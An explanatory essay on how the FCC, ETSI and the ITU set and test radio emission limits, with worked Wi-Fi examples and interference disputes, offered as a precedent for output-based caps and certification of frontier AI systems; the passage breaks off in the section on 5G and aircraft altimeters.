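# Radio emission limits and conformance testing as a precedent for capping and certifying frontier AI systems

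## Why does the law limit what a radio transmitter emits, and why compare AI with it?

Radio emission limits are legal maximums on the radio energy that a device may give off at stated frequencies. Conformance testing measures a sample product by a set method to check whether it meets those limits. Phones, wireless routers and garage-door openers must all meet such limits before they go on sale. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the limits, while European law works largely through technical standards.

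Frontier AI systems are general-purpose AI models at or near the best capability of their time, together with the software and tools through which people use them. A legislature that wants to restrain these systems can restrict what goes into making them, such as computing power, or what the finished systems do. Radio law has regulated what devices emit for most of a century. Whether AI law could similarly regulate what systems do depends partly on why radio needed limits.

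### Interference

A radio transmitter sends information by varying an electromagnetic wave, which spreads through space that everyone nearby shares. Two waves of the same frequency pass through each other unchanged, but they can cause problems at a receiver. *The Invisible Infrastructure*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, explains that a receiver may be unable to separate its intended signal from the others that reach its antenna, so the message comes out distorted or not at all. Engineers call this interference, and they call it harmful when it stops a service from working as intended. Interference doesn't use up the frequency, which is as usable as before once the interfering transmitter stops.

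Interference harms other radio users by degrees. Claude Shannon's law gives the most information that a channel can carry per second as C = B log₂(1 + S/N), where B is the channel's width in hertz, S the power of the wanted signal and N the power of the noise. A channel 20 million hertz wide, with a signal a hundred times stronger than the noise, can carry at most about 133 million bits per second. If a neighbour's device raises the noise tenfold, the maximum drops to about 69 million. Every radio system operates with some interference, and ICLE argues that a newcomer should not lose access merely for adding a little. Setting a legal limit therefore means judging how much interference to tolerate, and that amount is rarely zero.

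The person who causes radio interference usually does not suffer from it. ARRL, the association of American radio amateurs, describes the FCC's limits for low-power devices as a way to protect one neighbour's television reception from another neighbour's video game. The owner of the game console sees a perfect picture and has no reason to pay for better shielding, while the owner of the television may never learn where the noise comes from. Economists call this an externality. Sometimes the fault lies in the receiver, since a badly filtered one will pick up signals that a better one would reject. Congress recognised this in 1982, when it let the FCC set minimum standards for how well home electronics resist interference.

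### The terms, with a Wi-Fi router

Frequency is the number of cycles a wave completes each second, measured in hertz. A router on one common Wi-Fi channel transmits at around 2,437 megahertz (MHz), or 2.437 billion cycles a second. That channel lies inside a band, or range of frequencies, that runs from 2,400 to 2,483.5 MHz.

The router might transmit at 100 milliwatts, and a phone in another room might receive a hundred-millionth of that. Because the range is so wide, engineers express power ratios in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which every 10 dB is a factor of ten. The unit dBm measures power relative to one milliwatt, so the router transmits at 20 dBm, the phone receives −60 dBm, and the loss between them is 80 dB. A stray emission that is tiny compared with the router's own output can still swamp a signal as faint as the one the phone receives.

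An antenna can concentrate a transmitter's energy in one direction without adding any, as the mirror in a torch does. Equivalent isotropic radiated power (EIRP) accounts for this by multiplying the transmitter's power by the antenna's gain in its strongest direction. If the router's antenna has a gain of 3 dB, roughly a doubling, the EIRP is 23 dBm, or about 200 milliwatts.

Every transmitter emits some energy outside the band it needs. These unwanted emissions are called out-of-band when they fall close to the band and spurious when they fall farther away. Spurious emissions include harmonics, which appear at whole-number multiples of the transmitter's own frequency. The router's second harmonic falls at 4,874 MHz. In its 1987 proposal *Revision of Part 15 of the rules*, the FCC sought to close a range that includes this frequency to unlicensed transmitters. The range was on a list that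 protected safety services and users of very faint signals, such as radio astronomers. The FCC argued for strictness about spurious emissions because they carry no information and the device works without them, so removing them takes nothing from the customer.

### From crowded airwaves to tested devices

American law regulated radio stations before it regulated devices. The Radio Act of 1912 forbade anyone to transmit without a licence from the Secretary of Commerce. This was enough while there were more frequencies than stations, but that changed within a few years of the start of broadcasting. By November 1925, almost 600 stations occupied every broadcast channel and another 175 had applied for licences, according to the history that the U.S. Supreme Court gave in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943). The Secretary tried to make room by limiting stations' power and hours,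 but he had no authority to do so. The Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts* describes two rulings that left him unable to control the crowding. A 1923 ruling required him to license anyone who met the terms of the statute, and a 1926 ruling in a case against the Zenith company held that he could not add conditions of his own.

In July 1926 the Secretary gave up regulating the stations and urged them to regulate themselves. By the following February almost 200 new stations had started up, using any frequency they liked, and existing stations had raised their power as they wished. "With everybody on the air, nobody could be heard," the Supreme Court wrote. The Court was upholding the FCC's powers and had no reason to understate the chaos, but the sequence of events is hard to interpret any other way. Each station gained by transmitting at higher power, and the Secretary's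 appeal for restraint did not change that.

Congress created the Federal Radio Commission with the Radio Act of 1927. The commission had to fit 732 stations onto 89 wavelengths, according to the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' note *February 1927*. The Communications Act of 1934 replaced it with the FCC, which had the power to regulate a station's apparatus "with respect to its external effects". That phrase already contains the idea of judging equipment by what it emits.

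Congress did not give the FCC authority over manufacturers until 1968, when it added the present section 302 to the 1934 Act, codified as section 302a in Title 47 of the U.S. Code (2020). The 1934 Act's original section 302 is often cited as the source of this authority, but it divided the country into zones, and Congress repealed it in 1936. The present section lets the FCC make reasonable regulations on the "interference potential" of devices, and it forbids anyone to make, import, sell, ship or use a device that fails them. This moved control from the user to the factory and the port, which matters when millions of transmitters sit in people's homes.

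Meanwhile the FCC had found that a limit can also work as a permission. *A Selective History of Part 15 of the FCC Rules*, in In Compliance Magazine, recounts that the FCC's chief engineer, Ewell Jett, argued in 1938 for treating sufficiently weak, short-range emissions differently. That year the FCC let anyone operate a low-power device without an individual licence if its emissions stayed under a specified level and caused no harmful interference to licensed services. Wireless record players were among the first devices to benefit. The rules for such devices, known as Part 15, then grew by petition. Makers of wireless microphones, garage-door openers and cordless telephones each won their own provisions, and by 1987 the FCC was calling the result lengthy, inconsistent and in places too strict. It proposed general limits instead. A device that met them could use almost any frequency, with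 any bandwidth and any method of modulation (the way a signal carries its information), for any purpose. Because the FCC would no longer control how devices were designed, it had to tighten some of the limits.

Wi-Fi and Bluetooth developed under licence-free rules that the FCC adopted in May 1985, against the wishes of much of the industry. The rules opened three bands to civilian use of spread spectrum, a family of techniques that spread a signal over a much wider range of frequencies than it needs. The American military had developed these techniques to resist jamming. Michael Marcus, the FCC engineer who led the effort to open them to civilians, recounts in Marcus Spectrum's *Early Civil Spread Spectrum History* that he and his colleagues chose bands already set aside for industrial, scientific and medical equipment, partly because existing users objected everywhere else. The rules allowed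 up to one watt for almost any application. Mark Fowler, the FCC's chairman in 1985, recalls in TechRadar's *40 years ago, the FCC opened the 2.4 GHz spectrum* that a system of that power could now reach the market without a licence or a new rulemaking, which had not been possible before.

This story supports output limits less neatly than their advocates might wish, because the 1985 rules also prescribed a design. A product had to use spread spectrum to qualify. In 1990 the FCC also required certain systems to show at least 10 dB of "processing gain", a measure of how much the spreading helps the receiver. Some manufacturers had been selling cheap equipment that spread its signal in name only, and their rivals had complained. By Marcus's account, this later rule nearly kept Wi-Fi off the market, because people inside and outside the FCC doubted that an early version, 802.11b, satisfied it.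 The FCC chose not to pursue the question. Marcus had opposed the requirement, so he is not a neutral witness, but his account still supports the case for output limits, because the obstacle he describes was a rule about how the signal worked, not the cap on its power.

The last step was to hand much of the checking to private organisations. Congress permitted this in 1996. The FCC's order *Streamlining the Equipment Authorization Process* (1999), adopted in December 1998, created Telecommunication Certification Bodies with authority to approve equipment on the FCC's behalf. The FCC wanted faster approvals, staff free for enforcement, and a system that fit trade agreements under which countries accept each other's test results. It kept responsibility for waivers, enforcement and any equipment too new for a clear rule to apply. The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications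 Certification Bodies* (2026) counts 39 of these bodies, 23 of them in the United States.

### Who writes the limits

In the United States, the numerical emission limits in the FCC's rules are law. The European Union's 2014 Radio Equipment Directive instead states essential requirements in general terms, including that radio equipment must use the spectrum effectively and efficiently, and leaves the engineering detail to standards. The European Commission asks standards organisations to write these standards. The main one for radio is the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which is not a regulator and cannot compel anyone to comply.

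An ETSI standard gains legal force indirectly, when the EU's Official Journal cites it. It then becomes a harmonised standard in the full sense, and the law presumes that a product that meets it also meets the essential requirements the standard covers. ETSI stresses that following its standards is never compulsory. Manufacturers may prove compliance in another way, though most use the standard. National market surveillance authorities enforce the Directive. The European arrangement lets engineers revise a limit without a new act of parliament, and it also means that a body outside government drafts the figures most products have to meet in practice.

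### Carrying the idea over to AI

The radio model is attractive for AI because the regulator needs to know little about the inside of the product. The FCC limits what a device may emit, and the manufacturer, who knows the design better than any official, finds the cheapest way to comply. AI developers change their methods quickly, so a rule about a model's architecture would probably age as badly as the FCC's old provisions for particular gadgets. The economic reason for regulating is also similar, because a person defrauded by a criminal using an AI model may not be a customer of the company that built it. A test before release would put the burden of proof on the developer while faults are still comparatively cheap to fix. A developer whose system stayed under the cap could then release it without asking for individual permission.

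The radio precedent supports an output-side limit, which applies to what an AI system can do or does. An input-side limit applies to the computing power or data a developer uses to make the system. Input limits have a real advantage, because a developer can calculate the computation for a planned model before the model exists. Their weakness is that inputs can be a poor guide to outputs. For radio, an input limit would be a cap on the electricity a router draws from the wall. That would do little to control interference, since the router's processor and indicator lights use electricity too, and an efficient design gets more signal out of the same supply.

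AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes a related argument against relying on control of inputs. Nuclear controls work because a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium. AI has no comparable ingredient, because smugglers move advanced chips across borders and better algorithms get more out of the chips a developer already has. The essay argues against an export cartel modeled on nuclear controls, so it applies less to a modest rule that only uses computing power to decide which models to scrutinize.

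The same essay lists the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that coordinates radio use between countries, among better models for AI governance, alongside the bodies that oversee medicines and civil aviation. It does not discuss emission limits or equipment testing. The comparison seems to be largely undeveloped in print. If anyone has published a detailed proposal to cap and certify AI systems as regulators do transmitters, it is not well known.

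Anyone who did work it out would soon run into difficulties. Radio engineers agreed long ago on what to measure, but what to cap in an AI system is still an open question. A spurious emission is pure waste, whereas a model's skill at finding software flaws helps people repair software as well as attack it, so a cap could take away something users want. Another difficulty comes from the essay's own case against input controls. Trained models are software, which people can copy and share indefinitely. Section 302a works largely by controlling manufacture, import and sale, and a model that anyone can download for free may pass from one user to the next without any of these.

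## What exactly do the FCC and ETSI rules limit?

The router in the earlier example transmits at 100 milliwatts, with an EIRP of about 200 milliwatts. Its transmitter power is a tenth of what US law allows, but its EIRP is about twice the EU limit. Both regimes restrict how much power a device transmits in its own band, how much of that power it concentrates in a narrow range of frequencies, and how much escapes to other frequencies. Their limits differ considerably, and they state them in different ways.

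### Power inside the band

For Wi-Fi in the United States, section 15.247 of the FCC's rules caps a digitally modulated transmitter in the 2,400 to 2,483.5 MHz band at 1 watt (30 dBm) of conducted power, which is the power delivered to the antenna. If a device has several antennas, the cap applies to their combined power. The section is part of *Additional provisions to the general radiated emission limitations* (2026) in the eCFR, the US government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations.

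A Wi-Fi signal's power varies quickly, with brief peaks several times higher than its average. The manufacturer may apply the 1-watt limit either to the peak or to an average over the transmission that excludes any time the transmitter is off or turned down. A manufacturer that chooses the average must meet a tighter limit on emissions outside the band.

Conducted power does not include the antenna's gain, so the FCC allows the full watt only with an antenna gain of up to 6 dBi, meaning 6 dB relative to an imaginary antenna that radiates equally in every direction. For each decibel of gain above that, the transmitter must reduce its power by one decibel. This caps the EIRP at 36 dBm, or about 4 watts, whatever the antenna's gain.

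The condition depends on keeping the certified antenna on the device, and the FCC backs its limit on output with a few rules about hardware. The eCFR's *Subpart C—Intentional Radiators* (2026) bars most devices that emit radio energy on purpose from having a standard antenna socket that would accept any antenna. It also bans most separate sales of power amplifiers for these devices.

Fixed links between two points have looser limits. At 2.4 GHz, they must reduce transmitter power by only 1 dB for every 3 dB of antenna gain above the threshold. A dish with a gain of 24 dBi exceeds the threshold by 18 dB, so its transmitter power must drop by 6 dB to a quarter of a watt, which gives an EIRP of about 63 watts. In the 5.8 GHz band, such links need not reduce their power at all. This is probably because a narrow beam aimed at one receiver reaches few other people's antennas, although those few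 receive a stronger signal.

Section 15.247 also limits power spectral density, which is the amount of power in a given slice of spectrum. A digitally modulated transmitter may put no more than 8 dBm, about 6.3 milliwatts, into any 3 kilohertz (kHz). Without this limit, a device could put its whole watt on almost a single frequency and overwhelm a neighbour's narrow signal there. Spread evenly at the maximum density, 1 watt takes up about 475 kHz, close to the 500 kHz minimum signal width in the same section. An ordinary Wi-Fi channel is 20 MHz wide, so a router sending a full watt reaches the total power limit while its density is still some 16 dB below the density limit.

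### Outside the band

The basic American rule limits unwanted emissions relative to the transmitter's own signal. The tester finds the 100 kHz slice inside the band that holds the most power. Any 100 kHz slice outside the band must hold at least 20 dB less, or 30 dB less if the manufacturer measured the transmitter's power as an average. A stronger transmitter may thus emit more outside the band. Under the 20 dB limit, a transmitter that spreads 1 watt evenly over 20 MHz has 5 milliwatts in each 100 kHz and may emit up to 50 microwatts in a slice outside the band, while one with a tenth of the power, spread the same way, may emit up to 5 microwatts.

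Section 15.205 protects several dozen restricted bands, in which unlicensed devices may produce only spurious emissions. Those emissions must meet the general field-strength limits of section 15.209, however powerful the device's main signal is. One of these bands contains the main GPS frequency, 1,575.42 MHz, and another contains 1,420 MHz, where astronomers observe hydrogen.

| Frequency | Maximum field strength (microvolts per metre) | Distance from the device |
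|---|---|---|
| 9–490 kHz | 2,400 divided by the frequency in kHz | 300 m |
| 490–1,705 kHz | 24,000 divided by the frequency in kHz | 30 m |
| 1.705–30 MHz | 30 | 30 m |
| 30–88 MHz | 100 | 3 m |
| 88–216 MHz | 150 | 3 m |
| 216–960 MHz | 200 | 3 m |
| Above 960 MHz | 500 | 3 m |

Where two rows meet, the tighter limit applies, so an emission at exactly 960 MHz must stay under 200 microvolts per metre, not 500. Without this rule, a manufacturer and a regulator could disagree about whether the same measurement passes, and both be right.

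One restricted band runs from 2,483.5 to 2,500 MHz, starting where the Wi-Fi band ends. A transmitter's signal weakens gradually across frequencies rather than stopping at the edge of a band, so a router on the highest channels has to stay back from the edge or lower its power. For this reason, many American routers do not use those channels.

The router's second harmonic, at 4,874 MHz, falls inside the restricted band from 4.5 to 5.15 GHz, as does the second harmonic of every other frequency in the 2.4 GHz band. The limit in that band is 500 microvolts per metre at 3 metres.

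That figure is hard to compare with a limit in watts, but the conversion is short. A source that radiates equally in all directions spreads its power over a sphere, so the power crossing each square metre at distance d is EIRP / 4πd². The same quantity equals E² / 120π, where E is the field strength in volts per metre and 120π ohms is very nearly the impedance of free space. Setting the two equal gives:

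EIRP = (E × d)² / 30

With E at 0.0005 volts per metre and d at 3 metres, the EIRP is 0.0015² / 30, or 75 nanowatts. A main signal of 1 watt EIRP is about 13 million times stronger, a ratio of 71 dB. If the router used the full 4 watts EIRP allowed in the United States, the ratio would be 53 million. The limit is severe, though these ratios slightly overstate it, because the 75 nanowatts applies to each megahertz or so, and a harmonic spread over many megahertz can carry more in total.

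The router's third and fifth harmonics also land in restricted bands. Its fourth, at 9,748 MHz, does not, so the relative rule applies and a 1 watt transmitter may emit 50 microwatts in a 100 kHz slice. That is over 600 times the power allowed at the second harmonic, in a much narrower slice. Both harmonics come from the same imperfection in the amplifier, but their limits differ because of who else uses those frequencies.

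### The European limits

The European figures come from ETSI's *Wideband transmission systems; Data transmission equipment operating in the 2,4 GHz band* (2019), known as EN 300 328. Only the version cited in the Official Journal gives a presumption of conformity. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/2191* (2022), as consolidated in December 2025, cites version 2.2.2, which had replaced version 2.1.1 in an earlier decision published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

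For equipment that does not hop between frequencies, which includes ordinary Wi-Fi, the standard limits mean EIRP during a transmission burst to 20 dBm, or 100 milliwatts. The limit applies to every combination of power setting and intended antenna. Because EIRP already includes the antenna's gain, the standard needs no separate condition on gain, and a manufacturer that fits a higher-gain antenna has to turn the transmitter down to stay within the limit.

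The density limit is 10 dBm, or 10 milliwatts, in any megahertz, so a signal must be at least 10 MHz wide to use the full 100 milliwatts. This limit often restricts devices, unlike its American counterpart. A device whose signal is 1 MHz wide and does not hop may emit only 10 milliwatts in Europe, compared with 4 watts in the United States.

Outside the band, the European standard uses an emission mask, a line on a graph of power against frequency that the device's emissions must stay below. The limit falls in steps, each as wide as the device's channel. For a router with a 20 MHz channel, the mask allows −10 dBm (100 microwatts) per megahertz for the first 20 MHz beyond the band, then −20 dBm (10 microwatts) per megahertz for the next 20 MHz. The FCC uses stepped limits elsewhere in its rules, for example around 13.56 MHz, the frequency of contactless payment cards.

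In the spurious domain, which lies beyond the mask, ETSI allows −30 dBm (1 microwatt) per megahertz from 1 to 12.75 GHz. Below 1 GHz, the limits are set per 100 kHz and alternate between −36 dBm (250 nanowatts) and −54 dBm (4 nanowatts). The stricter limit applies largely in the bands used for television and FM radio. ETSI's table ends at 12.75 GHz, just above the router's fifth harmonic, while American rules can require measurements up to the tenth harmonic or beyond.

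The European standard also limits when or how much a device transmits, which section 15.247 does not do for Wi-Fi. A device transmitting above 10 milliwatts must either adapt to other users or limit how much it transmits. An adaptive device listens for at least 18 microseconds before transmitting. A 100 milliwatt device must wait if it detects more than 0.1 nanowatts per megahertz, and the threshold is somewhat higher for weaker devices. Wi-Fi products can meet the requirement with the listening procedure already in the Wi-Fi standard.

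A device that does not listen for other transmissions must keep its "medium utilisation" to 10% or less. The standard defines this as the device's power, as a fraction of 100 milliwatts, multiplied by the percentage of time it spends transmitting. A 100 milliwatt device may therefore transmit up to 10% of the time, and a 20 milliwatt device up to 50%. The formula limits power and transmission time together, on the view that a lower-power device can transmit for longer without causing more interference.

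### Which regime is stricter?

The American in-band limit is about 40 times higher than the European one. In the open, a transmitter at the American limit reaches about six times as far at a given signal strength, so it covers about 40 times the area. Its owner gets a longer link but causes interference for more neighbours. Radio waves behave the same way in both places, so we can't tell from physics which limit is right.

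The FCC limits are not always more permissive than the ETSI limits. The comparison below assumes a 20 MHz Wi-Fi channel and, for the FCC figure at the fourth harmonic, a transmitter operating at the full 1 watt.

| Where the emission falls | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| In the band, total EIRP | about 4 W | 100 mW |
| Just above the band, at 2,490 MHz | 75 nW | 100 µW per MHz |
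| Second harmonic, 4,874 MHz | 75 nW | 1 µW per MHz |
| Fourth harmonic, 9,748 MHz | 50 µW per 100 kHz | 1 µW per MHz |

Just above the band, American law is over a thousand times stricter than European rules. At the second harmonic it is about 13 times stricter, and at the fourth it is much looser. A claim that one side "regulates radio more tightly" can therefore be checked only if it specifies a frequency.

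The limits can also change when different services start using the protected frequencies. In the version of EN 300 328 that ETSI (2016) published, the strict limit of 4 nanowatts applied from 470 to 862 MHz. In the current version it stops at 694 MHz, and between there and 862 MHz a device may emit about 60 times more than before. This is probably because European governments were moving television out of the upper part of that range to make room for mobile phones, which did not need the same protection from stray noise. Routers were no less able to suppress those emissions than before. American limits may change too. In a note in section 15.247, the FCC warns that it may have to lower the power it allows between 902 and 928 MHz because of interference to government radars.

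Measurement can show whether a system is under a cap, but not where the cap should be. Competent regulators in the US and Europe had the same evidence but set Wi-Fi power limits that differ by a factor of 40, and Wi-Fi works in both places. The same limitation would apply to caps on AI systems.

### What makes a limit precise

The rule for the router's second harmonic is usable because it specifies the quantity to measure (electric field strength), the unit (microvolts per metre), the distance (3 metres) and the type of detector (one that reads the average). Section 15.35 adds a minimum measurement bandwidth of 1 MHz at these frequencies. If any of these were missing, two honest laboratories could measure the same router and disagree about whether it was legal.

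The rules need to specify a measurement distance because field strength falls as the instrument moves away from the device. A field of 500 microvolts per metre at 3 metres weakens to about 50 at 30 metres, so a manufacturer could otherwise pass almost any test by measuring from farther away.

Measurement bandwidth has a similar effect. A receiver that measures 1 MHz at a time collects ten times as much of a broad, noise-like emission as one that measures 100 kHz. The FCC's limit for wireless medical monitors in hospitals is 200 millivolts per metre, but the prescribed instrument measures only about 120 kHz at a time. According to the eCFR, the total signal across the band may therefore be higher than 200 millivolts per metre.

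The detector converts a fluctuating signal into one number. An average detector gives a low reading for short, rare bursts, while a peak detector registers them in full. Up to 1,000 MHz the FCC mostly requires a "quasi-peak" detector, which gives more weight to bursts that repeat often. Engineers designed it to approximate how much a noise would annoy someone listening to a radio, so the measurement itself includes a judgement about harm. Above 1,000 MHz the FCC limits the average but also caps peaks at 20 dB above the average limit, so that a device can't emit very strong bursts just because its average is low.

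A limit also has to specify the state of the device during the test. Under FCC rules, the laboratory runs the transmitter at maximum power with the highest-gain antenna of each type the manufacturer wants approved. Some sections also require the frequency to stay stable across temperatures from −20 to +50 °C and across supply voltages from 85% to 115% of the rated value. These limits apply to the most a device will emit in any setting its manufacturer intends, which may be well above what it emits in ordinary use.

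The European Commission has objected to a standard for being too loose about testing. EN 303 520, which covers the radio in swallowable medical cameras, let manufacturers negotiate some test methods with the laboratory and test at temperatures that might not match the intended use. According to EUR-Lex, the Commission concluded that this could affect whether a test demonstrated conformity, and it decided to cite the standard only with a restriction. It has attached similar notices to other standards, so a product can meet every clause of a standard and still lack the legal presumption of conformity on some point.

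Even a precisely defined limit can't be measured exactly. The 2016 version of EN 300 328 allowed an uncertainty of up to 6 dB, a factor of four in power in either direction, when a laboratory measured radiated emissions. Laboratories can work with that uncertainty because they know what they are measuring and how large the error might be. A cap on an AI system's ability to help with cyberattacks, for example, would need its own equivalents of the unit, the detector and the distance before anyone could estimate the measurement error.

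### The treaty behind both regimes

Radio waves cross borders, so governments have also agreed on international limits. Appendix 3 of the Radio Regulations, a treaty that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) administers, sets maximum levels for spurious emissions. For most transmitters, these emissions must be weaker than the main signal by 43 + 10 log₁₀ P decibels, where P is the transmitter's power in watts, or by 70 dB if that is less demanding. Up to about 500 watts, the formula works as an absolute cap of 50 microwatts, because the required reduction rises with the transmitter's power. A 1 watt transmitter must achieve 43 dB, for example, and a 10 watt transmitter 53 dB. Above about 500 watts, the 70 dB alternative applies and the permitted emission grows with power.

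The ITU's Recommendation SM.329 restates these treaty values as Category A and adds stricter sets that some countries have adopted. Category B, the European set, includes the EN 300 328 limit of 1 microwatt per megahertz at frequencies above 1 GHz. For the router's second harmonic, the treaty would allow 50 microwatts, Europe allows 1, and the United States allows 0.075. The treaty sets only a minimum standard, which each government tightens where it has something to protect.

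The boundary between out-of-band and spurious emissions also depends on which text applies. CEPT, the association of European postal and telecommunications authorities, explains that Appendix 3 generally puts it at 250% of the necessary bandwidth from the centre of the signal, though more specific definitions can override this. For the router, with a 20 MHz channel centred on 2,437 MHz, the general boundary is 2,487 MHz, but the steps of the mask in EN 300 328 run up to 2,523.5 MHz. An emission at 2,500 MHz is therefore spurious by the general definition and out-of-band by ETSI's, and the amount the router may emit there differs greatly between the two.

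The ITU also publishes generic masks for out-of-band emissions in Recommendation SM.1541. A later ITU report compared measurements of real digital transmitters with such limits and called the generic ones a "safety net". Digital television transmitters and a 25 GHz point-to-point link did far better than the masks required. Against other limits, cordless phone equipment passed only narrowly, and one digital radio transmitter appeared to exceed its mask at one point, for reasons that could not be determined. A mask that good equipment meets easily may still be useful against the worst equipment, but it does not push other manufacturers to improve.

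### One frequency, four limits

In 1987 the FCC complained that its own rules had become lengthy and inconsistent, and this is still partly true. It adopted general limits in 1989, but sections 15.217 to 15.257 now offer a long series of alternatives to them, most with their own frequencies, conditions and units.

At 2,450 MHz, in the middle of the Wi-Fi band, at least four different limits apply. Section 15.249 allows any kind of modulation but limits a device to 50 millivolts per metre at 3 metres, which the formula above converts to 0.75 milliwatts. A radio motion sensor may emit 500 millivolts per metre at the same distance, or 75 milliwatts. A Wi-Fi router may emit 4 watts, and a fixed link with the dish described earlier may emit 63 watts. The highest limit is more than 80,000 times the lowest. Noise of a given strength would affect a receiver the same way whether it came from a sensor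 or a router, so the strength of the interference alone cannot explain these differences.

This patchwork is defensible because each alternative limit allows extra power only with a restriction that makes that power less harmful. A garage-door opener at 315 MHz may produce about 6,000 microvolts per metre at 3 metres, some 30 times the general limit, but it must stop transmitting within five seconds of the user releasing the button. A single limit would have forced the FCC to choose between openers that work only from very close by and too much radio noise overall.

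The drawback is that the FCC has to decide what a device is for. The same section that allows the door opener excludes voice, video and the radio control of toys. Another section excludes cordless telephones from a band near 49 MHz, and a third allows only tags that identify the contents of shipping containers, used at least 40 kilometres from five named air force radar sites. Unlike the general limits, rules like these depend on what happens inside the product and why someone bought it. An inventor whose device fits none of the categories must keep to the general limits, which allow only much weaker emissions, or ask for a new rule.

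In 2024 the FCC adopted new rules for wireless microphones that use the emission masks in ETSI's EN 300 422-1 instead of masks of its own. The European Commission cites the same version of that standard, so a microphone maker has to meet the same masks in the US and the EU. Each government still sets its own power limits and permitted frequencies.

Part 15 of the FCC rules mostly limits transmitters' output, but a few provisions limit inputs instead, where output is hard for the people concerned to measure. In the AM broadcast band, an unlicensed transmitter can qualify if the power going into its final stage is no more than 100 milliwatts and its antenna, cable and ground wire together measure no more than 3 metres. Wavelengths in this band are hundreds of metres long, which makes the field near a small transmitter hard to measure and predict, whereas anyone can check the input power with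 a meter and the lengths with a tape measure. Section 15.235 offers a similar option to people who build their own devices at home.

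## Do limits on transmitters prevent interference?

Emission limits make interference weaker and rarer, but a device can meet every limit and still disrupt a receiver nearby. Suppose the router's second harmonic is at the American limit of 75 nanowatts. A simple antenna 3 metres away would pick up about 200 femtowatts of it (a femtowatt is a millionth of a nanowatt). Heat alone produces about 4 femtowatts of noise in each megahertz of a receiver's bandwidth, so the harmonic is about 50 times as strong as the noise at 3 metres and half as strong at 30 metres.

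Whether those 200 femtowatts do any harm depends on the signal the receiver is meant to pick up. They would not disrupt a receiver whose wanted signal is as strong as the one the phone gets from the router, about a million femtowatts, but they would ruin a radio astronomer's observation.

*Spectrum Management* (2024), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes two causes of interference between neighbouring bands. The first is stray energy from a transmitter that lands in the receiver's own band, where a filter can't remove it without also removing the wanted signal. The second is a receiver that picks up energy from the neighbouring band, even though the transmitter stays within that band. Limits on unwanted emissions help only with stray energy. When a receiver picks up a neighbour's lawful signal, the remedy is a better receiver, a weaker neighbouring signal or a wider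 gap between the bands.

### Many devices at once

Each limit applies to a single device, and neither the FCC nor ETSI limits how many Wi-Fi devices people may run in one place. If the devices are unrelated, so that their waves have no fixed timing relative to each other, their average powers simply add. When each of n devices delivers power P to a receiver, the total is nP, which in decibels is:

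10 log₁₀(nP) = 10 log₁₀ P + 10 log₁₀ n

Ten devices therefore produce a level 10 dB higher than one device does, and a thousand produce a level 30 dB higher. If a thousand routers were each 30 metres from the receiver and emitting at the legal limit for the second harmonic, their combined emissions would be about 500 times stronger than the noise. If each transmitted only a tenth of the time, the average would be 50 times the noise.

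Real devices are at different distances from a receiver. In open space, received power falls with the square of distance, so a thousand devices deliver as much power as one device about 32 times closer. If devices are spread evenly over flat ground, with ρ of them per square metre, a thin ring of radius r and width dr contains 2πρr dr devices, and each contributes power in proportion to 1/r². The total from R₁ to R₂ is therefore proportional to 2πρ ln(R₂/R₁). So the devices between 100 metres and 1 kilometre away contribute as much as those between 10 and 100 metres, because their greater number makes up for their distance.

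Buildings and terrain change this result. If power falls with the fourth power of distance, as it often roughly does near the ground, the nearer ring contributes 100 times as much as the farther one. A receiver in a flat therefore gets most of its interference from neighbours' devices, whereas an aircraft or satellite with a clear view of a city receives something closer to the full sum of the city's emissions.

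Regulators do cap total power in some cases. ICLE describes international limits on the combined power that satellites in lower orbits may direct toward geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Equator. It objects that these limits restrict networks even where no particular link is at risk. In 2026 the FCC moved toward a different test for some important satellite bands, based on how much data capacity the affected system loses, with a default threshold of 3%. Caps like these are workable because a few known operators control all the satellites, whereas a city's routers belong to many separate owners.

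### GPS and the network next door

LightSquared planned a national broadband network that would transmit from the ground on frequencies next to those of GPS. The FCC gave the company conditional permission in 2011. According to TV Technology's *FCC Seeks Feedback on Receiver Standard Alternative*, LightSquared failed to show that the network would not interfere with GPS devices, and it went bankrupt after investors had put in nearly $4 billion.

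The difficulty was the difference in strength between the two signals. A GPS signal reaches the ground at about a tenth of a femtowatt. With nothing in the way, a 10-watt ground transmitter a kilometre away delivers over 20 million times as much power, and a GPS receiver with a wide filter lets some of it in. TV Technology notes that GPS manufacturers were technically responsible for rejecting signals from neighbouring frequencies but had not expected powerful ground transmitters to use them. Their receivers had worked well for years alongside faint satellite signals, so customers had no reason to pay for a better filter.

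The company returned as Ligado Networks, and in 2020 the FCC conditionally approved a new plan using three 10 MHz blocks. The block closest to the main GPS frequency ended about 39 MHz below it. GPS industry groups asked the FCC to reconsider, as did the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which manages the federal government's use of spectrum. The FCC refused to suspend the approval in the meantime. AVweb's *FCC Refuses To Halt Ligado 5G Program* reports that the FCC cited strict conditions protecting GPS and the need for new wireless services.

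The FCC had not ruled on the petitions by June 2024, according to GAO. Ligado said it could not deploy its network because federal agencies would not cooperate with it on the interference work that the FCC's order required, and it sued the government in October 2023. Broadband Breakfast's *Why the FCC Must Reject Ligado’s Latest Plan*, an opinion piece hostile to the company, counts eight petitions still pending and accuses Ligado of missing every deployment deadline.

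Ligado now wants to use its frequencies from satellites owned by another company, AST SpaceMobile. Location Business News' *Satellite Safety Alliance Urges Reversal of Ligado Order* reports that more than 90 organisations opposed that plan too in May 2026. Fifteen years after the first permission, regulators have not settled who should pay to make the two services compatible.

### 5G and aircraft altimeters

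A radio altimeter measures an aircraft's height by bouncing radio waves off the ground, and automatic landing and collision-avoidance systems may rely on it. Altimeters use 4.2 to 4.4 GHz. In 2020 the FCC reassigned the frequencies from 3.7 to 3.98 GHz, part of the "C-band", from satellite services to mobile networks, and companies bid over $81 billion for them. This left a gap of 220 MHz between the mobile networks and the altimeters, but the performance standard for altimeters dated from 1980, decades before 5G.

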